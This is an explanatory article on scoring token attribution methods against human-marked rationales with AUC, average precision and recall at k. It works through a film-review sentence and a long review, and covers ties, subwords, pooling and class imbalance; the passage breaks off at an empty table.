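# Scoring token attributions against human rationales with AUC, average precision and recall at k

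## Token attributions, human rationales and the rarity of marked tokens

A token attribution is a score for how much one token in a text contributed to a model's output. Tokens are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks into which a language model divides text. If a classifier labels a film review as negative, an attribution method gives each token in the review a score, and a high score for "dull" means that "dull" contributed a lot to that label. The many attribution methods can give conflicting scores for the same model and text, so researchers need a way to judge them. One common check is to have people mark the words that justify the label, then see whether the method ranks those words above the others. Three metrics for that ranking are the area under the ROC curve (AUC), average precision (AP) and recall at k (R@k).

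### Attributions

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, define attribution for models that generate text. Given the input tokens x₀ to x_{T−1} and the next token x_T that the model predicts, an attribution method returns one score sᵢ for each input token, and a higher sᵢ means that xᵢ mattered more to the prediction. For a classifier the definition is the same, with a label in place of the predicted token. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) sorts the methods into three broad groups, according to where the scores come from:

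- Attention methods use the weights with which a Transformer (the network design behind current language models) mixes information from one token into another.
- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's numerical representation, and often multiply the result by that representation.
- Perturbation methods delete, mask or add noise to tokens and record how much the output changes.

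LIME, a widely used method, deletes random words from a text, fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. Some authors classify it as a perturbation method, and others put it in its own group.

### Human rationales

The term "rationale" in this sense goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). Annotators chose labels and highlighted the evidence for each one, and the aim was to train classifiers on fewer examples. Such highlights only later became a standard for judging explanations.

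An example comes from Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, which reports on a competition for systems that rate machine translations and point to the words behind a low rating. Annotators rated each translation and highlighted the errors that explained their rating. One Romanian sentence means "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." The machine translation came out as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two of them highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". A majority vote turns these highlights into a rationale of three tokens, stored as ones and zeros:

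| Serbian | troops | started | pursuing | Austria | on | 20 | August | in | withdrawal | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The vote discards information, because "August", which one annotator thought was part of the problem, gets the same zero as "troops", which nobody did. An attribution method can therefore lose points for ranking highly a word that one annotator marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a majority-vote mask a hard rationale and one that keeps a graded value for each token a soft rationale. Annotators often disagree. In the Eval4NLP data, their agreement on the translated words, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.45 for Estonian–English to 0.67 for Romanian–English.

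The labelling procedure also affects how many tokens are marked. An older dataset contains the same Romanian sentence, with labels from an automatic comparison between the machine translation and a human correction. That comparison has no operation for moving a word, and it labels all eleven tokens as errors.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A method whose scores match the human rationale has found the words that people consider relevant, but the model may not have used those words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasoning. A plausible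 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one.

AUC, AP and R@k against a human rationale measure only plausibility, in the narrow sense of agreement with marks that annotators made without seeing any explanation. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) concede that high agreement does not necessarily mean that the scores explain the model's prediction, but they assume that users will find explanations with high agreement easier to understand.

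Tests of faithfulness usually change the text instead. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highest-scored tokens are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, and a small drop is good. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured both faithfulness and agreement with human rationales on a benchmark of seven English datasets, and the two often favoured different methods. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the annotators than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a precision-recall measure), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, likewise found that the methods that agreed best with human rationales were not the most faithful ones when the task was to decide whether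 one sentence follows from another.

Human rationales score only moderately on faithfulness tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran these tests on six datasets, treating the annotators' marks as if a method had produced them. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, the marks reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that reproduced the human marks exactly would therefore get a perfect plausibility score but the same middling faithfulness scores.

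### Precision, recall and the trouble with a single F1

The ranking metrics build on four counts. Suppose that someone takes the highest-scored tokens of a text as the method's selection and compares them with the rationale. A true positive (TP) is a marked token in the selection, and a false positive (FP) is an unmarked token in the selection. A false negative (FN) is a marked token that the selection misses, and a true negative (TN) is an unmarked token that it rightly leaves out. Three ratios follow:

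- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the fraction of selected tokens that carry a mark;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the fraction of marked tokens in the selection;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the fraction of unmarked tokens in the selection.

F1 combines the first two into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

All of these depend on how many tokens are selected. For example, a method might give its five highest scores in the translated sentence, in order, to "Austria", "withdrawal", "20", "August" and "in".

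| Tokens selected | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.57 and then rises to 0.75, even though the attributions don't change. A single F1 score therefore depends on both the method's ranking and where the experimenter chose to stop.

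Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) averages F1 over 19 selections, and also reports a version that selects as many tokens as the annotators marked in each text. Precision and recall then have the same denominator, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Their shared value is R@K, which is recall at k with k set to the number of marked tokens.

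AUC and AP avoid the choice of a cutoff by covering every possible one. AUC is the chance that a random marked token outscores a random unmarked one, and AP is the average of the precision values at the ranks where the marked tokens appear. Both use only the order of the scores. *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2021) uses ranking metrics because attribution methods return continuous scores, while F1 needs yes-or-no predictions. It computes each metric within a sentence and then averages over sentences, since a score of 0.3 in one text need not mean the same as 0.3 in another. It excludes sentences in which every word or no word was an error, because the metrics are undefined there.

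The two kinds of metric can disagree about which model is better. Muscato and colleagues trained models on about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians, using human rationales to guide the models' attention. One model, trained on majority-vote rationales, had a token F1 of 0.552 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.607. Another, trained on graded rationales, had a much lower F1 of 0.322 but a higher area of 0.663. The second model put the marked tokens nearer the top of its ranking, but F1 did not reflect this because it uses a fixed cut-off.

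### How few tokens people mark

The rationale share of a text is the fraction of its tokens that belong to the rationale. It is usually well below one half, which is called class imbalance, and it tends to be smallest in long documents.

| Dataset | Texts | Average length in tokens | Rationale share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | reports of medical trials | 4,761 | 1.3% | DeYoung and colleagues |
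| BoolQ | Wikipedia articles | 3,580 | 6.6% | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Movie Reviews | film reviews | 774 | 9.4% | DeYoung and colleagues |
| WikiAttack | comments by Wikipedia editors | 52 | 19.1% | Carton and colleagues |
| Eval4NLP 2021 | machine-translated sentences | 18–24 | 12–21% | Fomicheva and colleagues |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | snippets of film reviews | 19 | 34.6% | Carton and colleagues |
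| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | tweets | 21 | 49% | Atanasova and colleagues |

The tweets are an exception. Annotators marked about half of the tokens, an average of about 10 out of 20.5 per tweet.

The share of marked tokens depends a good deal on the instructions to annotators. The original annotators of the film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence. When DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for a subset of the reviews, the share was 19.1%, about double. For Evidence Inference, it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. Incomplete rationales also affect the scores, because highly ranked tokens that a more thorough annotator would have marked count as false positives. The Eval4NLP guidelines asked for all the words needed to justify the rating and no others, which gave shares of 18% for Estonian–English and 13% for Romanian–English. Labels from corrected translations of the same sentences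 gave 26% and 22%.

An average share can also hide large differences between labels. Carton and colleagues report that in WikiAttack, where the rationales are personal attacks, people marked about 35% of the tokens in comments with an attack and under 5% in comments without one.

When marked tokens are rare, a selection can have low precision and still have a low false positive rate. In an Evidence Inference article of average length, a marked share of 1.3% is roughly 64 tokens. A selection of 128 tokens that included all 64 would have a precision of only 0.50, but its false positive rate would be 0.014, because the 64 wrong tokens are a small fraction of the roughly 4,700 unmarked ones. AUC depends on the false positive rate, while AP depends on precision.

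How good a given score is also depends on the share of marked tokens. DeYoung and colleagues included a baseline that gave every token a random score. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.014 on Evidence Inference, 0.074 on BoolQ and 0.186 on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Each value is close to the share of marked tokens in that dataset. Attention scored 0.506 on Evidence Inference, about 36 times the random value, but its 0.244 on MultiRC was only about 1.3 times the random value. On Evidence Inference, gradients scored 0.016, barely above the random baseline, and LIME scored 0.014, the same as the baseline. CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions, is an exception to the match between share and random score, since about 27% of its tokens are marked but random scores reached 0.594.

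### How the metrics came into use

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues used F1 to measure overlap with the human rationale for models that select part of the text and discard the rest. For models that score every token, they reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots precision against recall as the selection grows from the top-scored token to the whole text.

The following year, Atanasova and colleagues used average precision, one way to estimate that area. They computed it for each text and took the mean over the dataset, which is called mean average precision. They compared attribution methods on five properties, including agreement with human rationales, across three classification tasks and three network designs.

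AUC, AP and R@K appeared together in 2021, when Fomicheva and colleagues used sentence-level ratings of translations to find word-level errors. They reported AP alongside AUC because AUC "can be overly optimistic for imbalanced data", and borrowed recall at top K (R@K) from information retrieval. They also reported the proportion of sentences in which the top-scored word was an error. The Eval4NLP competition adopted AUC, AP and R@K the same year and ranked teams by their average position across the three.

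Later work has often kept using precision and recall. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) extended mean average precision from single tokens to pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Muscato and colleagues reported AUPRC in May 2026, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) uses average precision against human annotations as a sign of plausibility.

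## Scoring one sentence by hand

In this constructed example, a classifier labels a sentence from a film review as negative: "The film looks great, but the plot is dull and by the end I stopped caring about anyone." The sentence has 20 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. Annotators mark "dull", "stopped" and "caring" as the reason for the label, so the rationale share is 15%. An attribution method ranks "dull" 1st, "caring" 4th and "stopped" 10th. Each row of the table describes the selection from the top of the ranking down to that row's token.

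| Rank | Token | Marked | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2 | great | no | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 3 | but | no | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | caring | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 5 | plot | no | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 6 | film | no | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 7 | end | no | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 8 | looks | no | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
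| 9 | anyone | no | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 10 | stopped | yes | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | (last token) | no | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ranks 11 to 20 are function words and punctuation. None of them is marked, so their order doesn't affect the three metrics.

In the general formulas, n is the number of tokens (20), K is the number of marked tokens (3), and r_j is the rank of the j-th marked token from the top. Here r₁ = 1, r₂ = 4 and r₃ = 10.

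### AUC

AUC compares every marked token with every unmarked one. With 3 marked and 17 unmarked tokens there are 3 × 17 = 51 pairs, and a pair is misordered if the unmarked token has the higher score. No unmarked token outranks "dull". Two outrank "caring" ("great" and "but"), and seven outrank "stopped". That makes 9 misordered pairs, so AUC = 1 − 9/51 = 0.82. The general formula is

AUC = 1 − [(r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 2) + … + (r_K − K)] / [K × (n − K)],

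because r_j − j is the number of unmarked tokens above the j-th marked one. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write the same quantity as a sum over pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the marked token scores higher, as one half if the two scores are equal and as 0 otherwise, and the sum is then divided by the number of pairs.

The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the selection grows. In the example, the curve rises by 1/3 at each marked token and moves right by 1/17 at each unmarked one. Its height is 1/3 for the first 2/17 of the width, 2/3 for the next 5/17 and 1 for the last 10/17. The area underneath is 2/51 + 10/51 + 30/51 = 42/51, which is 0.82 again. The two calculations agree because the steps divide the unit square into 51 equal cells, one for each pair, and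 the 9 cells above the curve are the misordered pairs.

### Average precision

Average precision uses the precision values in the rows of the marked tokens. These are 1/1 for "dull", 2/4 for "caring" and 3/10 for "stopped", and their mean is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.30)/3 = 0.60. In general,

AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + K/r_K) / K.

The measure comes from search engine research. In Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, relevant documents correspond to marked tokens, and a query corresponds to a text.

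AP also corresponds to an area, this time under the precision-recall curve. That curve has a saw-tooth shape: precision drops at each unmarked token while recall stays put, and both jump at the next marked token. The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, is

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the n-th score threshold. In the example, recall increases by 1/3 at each marked token and by nothing at the others, so the unmarked rows drop out of the sum. What remains is three rectangles of width 1/3 and heights 1.00, 0.50 and 0.30. The function's documentation includes a four-item example that is handy for checking code: the positive items rank 1st and 3rd, and AP is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

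AP depends more than AUC on the order of tokens at the top of the ranking. If "dull" and "great" trade places at the top, AP falls from 0.60 to 0.43, but AUC only from 0.82 to 0.80. If "stopped" instead trades places with the token at rank 11, AUC again falls to 0.80, but AP only falls to 0.59. Every such swap of neighbours changes AUC by 1/51, wherever it happens in the ranking.

An older version of average precision smooths out the saw-teeth. For each of the eleven recall levels 0.0, 0.1, …, 1.0, it takes the highest precision at that level or any higher one, then averages the eleven values. According to Stanford NLP, this was the traditional summary in the early TREC evaluations, a long-running series of tests of search systems. For the film sentence, the eleven values are four of 1.00, three of 0.50 and four of 0.30. Their mean is 0.61, which differs slightly from 0.60 because the formula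 is different.

### Recall at k, with k fixed or matched to the rationale

Recall at k is the number of marked tokens with a rank of k or better, divided by K. The example gives R@3 = 0.33, R@5 = 0.67 and R@10 = 1.00. Recall can only grow with k, while precision and F1 can go either way:

| k | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
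| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Recall at k can use the same k for the whole dataset, such as 5. This suits a tool that always highlights five words, and it doesn't require knowing how many words the annotators marked. But the scores are hard to compare across texts. A text with ten marked tokens cannot get an R@5 above 0.50 even if the ranking is perfect, while a text with one marked token gets 1.00 if that token is anywhere in the top five. Stanford NLP describes a similar problem with precision at a fixed k, where even a perfect system has a precision at 20 of only 0.4 if 8 documents are relevant to the query.

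The other way is to set k for each text to its number of marked tokens. This is R@K, which is R@3 for the film sentence. Recall, precision and F1 are then equal, as the row for k = 3 shows, and a perfect ranking always scores 1. Search researchers call this R-precision, or the break-even point.

R@K still evaluates the ranking at only one point. In the example, "caring" is one place below the cutoff. Moving it up to rank 3 would double R@K to 0.67, but moving it down to rank 20 would leave R@K at 0.33. Stanford NLP remarks that it is somewhat unclear why this particular point should matter, but reports that R-precision correlates highly with mean average precision in practice. Because K comes from the annotations, nobody could use this cutoff to choose which words to highlight in an unannotated text.

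### The formulas in two papers

The published definitions differ in ways that matter to anyone who turns them into code. Fomicheva and colleagues, who used the metrics to find translation errors, print this formula for recall:

Rec@TopK = (1/k) Σ w_j, summed over the k words with the highest attributions.

Here w_j is 1 if word j is an error and 0 if it is correct, and k is the number of errors in the sentence. The formula gives recall only with that choice of k. With k fixed at 5, it would give the film sentence's precision, 2/5 = 0.40, instead of its recall, 0.67.

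Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, used the same three metrics for sentiment classifiers that they trained to agree with human rationales. Their recall formula divides by the number of marked tokens instead, so it works for any k. It counts the marked tokens whose rank is strictly less than k, which is right if ranks start at 0, as indices do in most programming languages. If ranks start at 1, the condition leaves out the k-th token, and R@10 for the film sentence would be 0.67 rather than the correct 1.00.

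Fomicheva and colleagues give no formula for AP. Ferreira and colleagues do, but it contains a misprint:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rn − 1) Pₙ.

The subscript n − 1 is printed on the main line. If "Rn" means Rₙ, the bracket always equals −1, and the formula gives about −6.1 for the film sentence. The mistake is probably only in the typesetting, because the surrounding text describes AP as a weighted average of precision scores, which matches the correct formula in scikit-learn. Fomicheva and colleagues' printed formula for the proportion of sentences whose top-scored word is an error has a similar mistake. It tests whether the word's attribution equals 1, but it should test whether the word's label equals 1.

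The names are also easy to mix up. Ferreira and colleagues list ERASER among earlier studies that used the area under the ROC curve, but the ERASER paper describes the area under the precision-recall curve.

### Straight lines or steps

There is more than one way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. Stepwise AP adds up rectangles, while the trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area below them.

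In the film sentence, both rules give the first third of the recall axis a height of 1.00. Between recall 1/3 and 2/3, the stepwise rule uses the precision at "caring", 0.50, while the trapezoid rule averages that with the precision just before it, 0.33, to get 0.42. In the last third, the stepwise rule uses 0.30, and the trapezoid rule averages 0.22 and 0.30 to get 0.26. The total area under the trapezoid rule is (1.00 + 0.42 + 0.26)/3 = 0.56, compared with 0.60 for stepwise AP.

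If all the scores are different, the trapezoid rule never gives a higher value than the stepwise sum. Just before the j-th marked token, j − 1 of the r_j − 1 selected tokens are marked, and that fraction is never larger than j/r_j. Each straight line therefore averages the stepwise value with one that is equal or lower. With thousands of items, the gap almost disappears. Baygin and colleagues calculated both areas for 10,000 constructed cases, 100 of them positive, and got 0.354 with steps and 0.353 with straight lines.

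Software often uses one name for both quantities. The AUPRC function in ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations of text classifiers, applies the trapezoid rule, and a comment in its code attributes the metric to ERASER. The "auprc" function in tint, another attribution library, calls scikit-learn's stepwise function. The same ranking of the film sentence would score 0.56 in ferret and 0.60 in tint. Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the documentation for another metrics library, treats AP as equivalent to AUPRC. DeYoung and colleagues write that they obtain the ERASER curve by "sweeping a threshold over token scores", which fits either rule.

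Before version 0.19, scikit-learn's average precision function joined the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, so the same code that now gives 0.60 would have given about 0.56. A paper that reports "AUPRC" should name the rule it used, or at least the library and version.

### Ties

So far every token has had a different score, but many attribution methods produce ties. LIME's linear model, for instance, is sparse, so many words may have a coefficient of exactly zero.

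If only the top five tokens of the film sentence have non-zero scores, "stopped" ties at zero with 14 unmarked tokens. Two unmarked tokens still outrank "caring", and three ("great", "but" and "plot") outrank "stopped". AUC counts each tie as half a misordered pair, so the 14 ties add 7. The total is 2 + 3 + 7 = 12, and AUC falls from 0.82 to 1 − 12/51 = 0.76.

For stepwise AP, any threshold that selects "stopped" also selects every other token with a score of zero, so all 20 tokens are selected and precision is 3/20 = 0.15. AP is then (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.15)/3 = 0.55, the same as if "stopped" had come last. AP would range from 0.55 to 0.67 over all possible orders of the tied tokens, with an average of 0.59. AUC doesn't need to be averaged this way, because counting ties as one half already gives the average over all orders.

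The trapezoid rule behaves differently, since it draws one long straight line across the whole group of tied tokens:

| Attribution scores | AUC | Stepwise AP | Trapezoid area |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 different | 0.824 | 0.600 | 0.559 |
| five different, fifteen at zero | 0.765 | 0.550 | 0.564 |
| all 20 at zero | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.575 |

AUC and stepwise AP both fall as the scores lose information, but the trapezoid area rises slightly. In the last row, every token has the same score, yet the trapezoid area is higher than for the original ranking. This happens because software conventionally starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. When all scores are tied, the only other point has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.15, so the area under the straight line between them is (1 + 0.15)/2 = 0.575.

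Baygin and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. When they rounded the scores of their 10,000 cases to seven distinct values, stepwise AP fell from 0.354 to 0.230, while the trapezoid area rose from 0.353 to 0.412. The scikit-learn documentation also warns that linear interpolation "can be too optimistic". Stepwise AP is safer for attributions with many zeros.

Ties also affect recall at k. R@3 and R@5 stay the same in the example, but R@10 depends on which five of the fifteen zero-scored tokens are placed in the top ten. If the sorting routine keeps tied tokens in text order, "stopped" falls outside the top ten because it comes late in the sentence, and R@10 is 0.67. Reversing their order would give 1.00. Averaging over many random tie-breaks gives 0.78.

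### Signs, subwords and special tokens

Before computing any metric, we need to decide which scores enter the ranking. The first decision is how to treat negative scores. Gradient methods and LIME can give a token a negative attribution, which means the token counted against the predicted label. Attention weights are never negative. Ferreira and colleagues compared both kinds of scores, including signed scores from a version of DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through the network.

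In the film sentence, "great" is evidence against the negative label. It ranks 2nd if the method's scores are absolute values, which measure how much a token mattered in either direction. If the method keeps the sign and "great" is the only token with a negative score, "great" drops to the bottom and the marked tokens move up to ranks 1, 3 and 9. With the same model and annotations, AUC increases from 0.82 to 0.86, AP from 0.60 to 0.67 and R@K from 0.33 to 0.67.

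Signed scores seem the better match when annotators marked the evidence for a label. Absolute values make more sense if they marked everything relevant, including evidence against it. The sort direction needs particular care for a model that predicts translation quality, because an error should lower the prediction and so receive a negative score. Sorting from high to low would then put the errors at the bottom. Reversing the film ranking in the same way would give an AUC of 0.18 and an AP of 0.12.

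A third option is to clip negative scores to zero. Ferret has a setting for this, and a comment in its code links to the code for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech with human rationales. Clipping keeps the order of the positive scores but ties all the negative ones. If every score in a sentence is negative, they all become zero, and ferret's trapezoid rule would then give the 0.575 in the last row of the table above.

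Language models also split words into pieces, while annotators usually mark whole words. Fomicheva and colleagues had error labels for whole words, so they gave each word the highest score among its pieces. Other rules can change the ranking. Suppose the model splits "stopped" into "stop" and "ped", with scores of 0.06 and 0.05, and the five unmarked words just above it score between 0.07 and 0.10. Taking the maximum gives "stopped" a score of 0.06 and keeps it at rank 10. Adding the scores gives 0.11, which moves it up to rank 5 if "caring" scores higher than 0.11. AP then rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.92. Sums favour words with many pieces, which tend to be long or rare. Taking the mean avoids this but gives a low score to a word with one important piece and several unimportant ones.

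Another option is to leave the scores alone and copy each word's label to its pieces. If the two pieces of "stopped" take ranks 10 and 11, the sentence has 21 tokens, four of them marked. AUC falls to 0.76 and AP to 0.54, but R@K rises from 0.33 to 0.50 because the cutoff moves down to rank 4 and now includes "caring". This approach also gives more weight to words with many pieces than to words with few.

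Models add special tokens, such as markers for the start and end of the input. Annotators can't mark these, yet some attribution methods give them high scores. If two such markers ranked above every word in the film sentence, AP would fall to 0.31 and AUC to 0.74. Ferret can strip the first and last tokens before it calculates the metrics. A whole part of the input can also be left out of the ranking. The translation model of Fomicheva and colleagues takes both the source sentence and its translation as input, but they ranked only the words of the translation because only those had the labels they wanted to predict.

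### From one text to a whole dataset

A study needs one score for hundreds or thousands of texts. Per-text averaging calculates the metric for each text and takes the mean. Pooling ranks the tokens from all the texts together and calculates the metric once.

Per-text and pooled scores can be very different, because pooling compares tokens from different texts. Suppose two texts each have four tokens, one of which is marked. In the first text, the marked token scores 0.9 and the others score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In the second, the marked token scores 0.05 and the others score 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The marked token ranks first in each text, so per-text AUC and AP are both 1. In the pooled ranking, the second text's marked token comes 5th, behind three unmarked tokens from the first text, so pooled AUC is 0.75 and pooled AP is 0.70.

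Differences in scale like this are common. If a method's scores sum to 1 over the whole text, as attention weights do, the average token gets 0.05 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.002 in a text of 500. Gradient scores can vary with the model's confidence. Fomicheva and colleagues averaged over sentences for this reason. Dividing all the scores in a text by a positive constant keeps their order, so it doesn't change a per-text metric, but it can change a pooled one.

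Pooling can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose that annotators marked three of the four tokens in one text and one of the four in another, and that a method gives every token 0.9 in the first text and 0.1 in the second. Its per-text AUC is 0.50 because all tokens in the same text get the same score. Its pooled AUC is 0.75, only because it gives higher scores to the text with more marks. Such scores may help identify texts with many errors, but they don't show where the errors are within a text.

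Per-text averaging also counts a tweet as much as a long article, whereas long texts dominate a pooled score. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 700 recording segments from 10 constructed participants, the pooled accuracy was 0.857, but the mean of the participants' own accuracies was only 0.691, because three participants with many segments dominated the pooled figure. Treating the segments as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.829 to 0.881 for the pooled accuracy, and resampling whole participants widened it to 0.677 to 0.916. Tokens from the same text aren't independent either, so a confidence interval for a plausibility score should come from resampling whole texts.

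Per-text scores tend to vary a lot. Stanford NLP reports that a single search system's average precision commonly ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across queries, and that scores vary less between systems on the same query than between queries for the same system. If texts behave the same way, it makes sense to compare two attribution methods text by text on the same sample. The mean from one set of texts is a poor guide to the mean from another, especially for AP, whose chance level depends on the rationale share.

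Texts whose tokens are all marked or all unmarked need separate treatment. If no token is marked, AUC is undefined because there are no pairs to compare, and AP and R@K both divide by zero. If every token is marked, AUC is still undefined, but AP and R@K equal 1 for any ranking, so they give no information about the method. It is sensible to leave out both kinds of text, as Fomicheva and colleagues do.

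Software may replace an undefined value without a warning. Baygin and colleagues show that scikit-learn can return an undefined precision as 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on one option. The choice can distort a per-text average. If a method has a mean AP of 0.60 on texts with marks, and the tenth of the dataset without marks is scored as zero, the mean falls to 0.54.

Excluding texts that have only one kind of token also discards useful tests, such as translations with no errors. A good error detector should give every word in such a translation a low score, but a per-text ranking metric cannot measure that. Pooling tokens across texts keeps these translations in the evaluation, with their tokens counted as unmarked, but this only helps methods whose scores are comparable across texts. For most attribution methods, it is better to average over the texts that have both marked and unmarked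 tokens and to report how many texts were left out.

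## A long review with few marked tokens

The film sentence has a rationale share of 15%, which is high for a whole document. In a second constructed example, a film review has 800 tokens and annotators marked 16 of them, so the rationale share is 2%. Two attribution methods rank the tokens differently:

- Ranking A starts with 40 unmarked tokens. All 16 marked tokens follow at ranks 41 to 56, and the other 744 unmarked tokens come last.
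- Ranking B starts with 12 marked tokens. All 784 unmarked tokens follow, and the other 4 marked tokens are at the very bottom, at ranks 797 to 800.

A could come from a method that scores names and punctuation above opinion words, and B from one that finds most of the reviewer's complaints but misses one sentence entirely.

### Scoring the two rankings

AUC compares each of the 16 marked tokens with each of the 784 unmarked tokens, which gives 16 × 784 = 12,544 pairs. In A, each marked token has 40 unmarked tokens above it, so 640 pairs are misordered and the AUC is 1 − 640/12,544 = 0.95. In B, the first 12 marked tokens have no unmarked tokens above them, but each of the last 4 has all 784 above it, so 3,136 pairs are misordered and the AUC is 1 − 3,136/12,544 = 0.75.

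In A, the j-th marked token is at rank 40 + j, where precision is j/(40 + j). These precisions rise from 1/41 = 0.02 to 16/56 = 0.29 and sum to 2.68, so AP is 2.68/16 = 0.17. In B, precision is 1 at each of the first 12 marked tokens. At the last four it is 13/797, 14/798, 15/799 and 16/800, which add only 0.07 to the sum, so AP is 12.07/16 = 0.75.

R@16 is 0 for A, because its top 16 tokens are all unmarked, and 12/16 = 0.75 for B.

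| Ranking | AUC | AP | R@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 unmarked tokens, then all 16 marked ones | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| B: 12 marked tokens first, the other 4 last | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AUC puts A well ahead, while AP and R@16 put B well ahead.

### Why the order reverses

AUC penalises a marked token in proportion to the number of unmarked tokens ranked above it. In A, 40 of the 784 unmarked tokens rank above every marked token, so each marked token loses about 5% of its credit. In B, a quarter of the marked tokens lose all their credit and the rest lose none, so the average loss is 25%.

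AP depends on how many unmarked tokens rank above each marked token, relative to the number of marked tokens found so far, which is small early in a ranking. If A started with 2 unmarked tokens instead of 40, its AP would be 0.75, about the same as B's. Two unmarked tokens at the top of this review's ranking therefore lower AP about as much as four marked tokens at the bottom. For AUC, the two unmarked tokens would create 32 misordered pairs, compared with 3,136 for the four marked tokens.

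*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example of a similar reversal, with 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples. One curve had an AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other had a higher AUC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of 0.038.

They also proved that one method's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. The metrics can therefore rank two methods in opposite orders on the same text only if the ROC curves cross, although R@K may show a tie even if they don't. Here, B's ROC curve jumps to a recall of 0.75 and stays there until the right-hand edge. A's curve stays at zero until the false positive rate reaches 0.05, then rises to 1, crossing B's on the way.

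### How precision changes with the rationale share

Suppose that a text has n tokens and a rationale share of p, so that pn tokens are marked and (1 − p)n are not. A selection with a true positive rate of TPR (another name for recall) contains TPR × pn marked tokens. If its false positive rate is FPR, it also contains FPR × (1 − p)n unmarked ones. In the ratio for precision, n cancels:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

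Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation using the ratio of positives to negatives instead of the share of positives. The table applies the formula to a selection that contains 80% of the marked tokens and 10% of the unmarked ones.

| Rationale share | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
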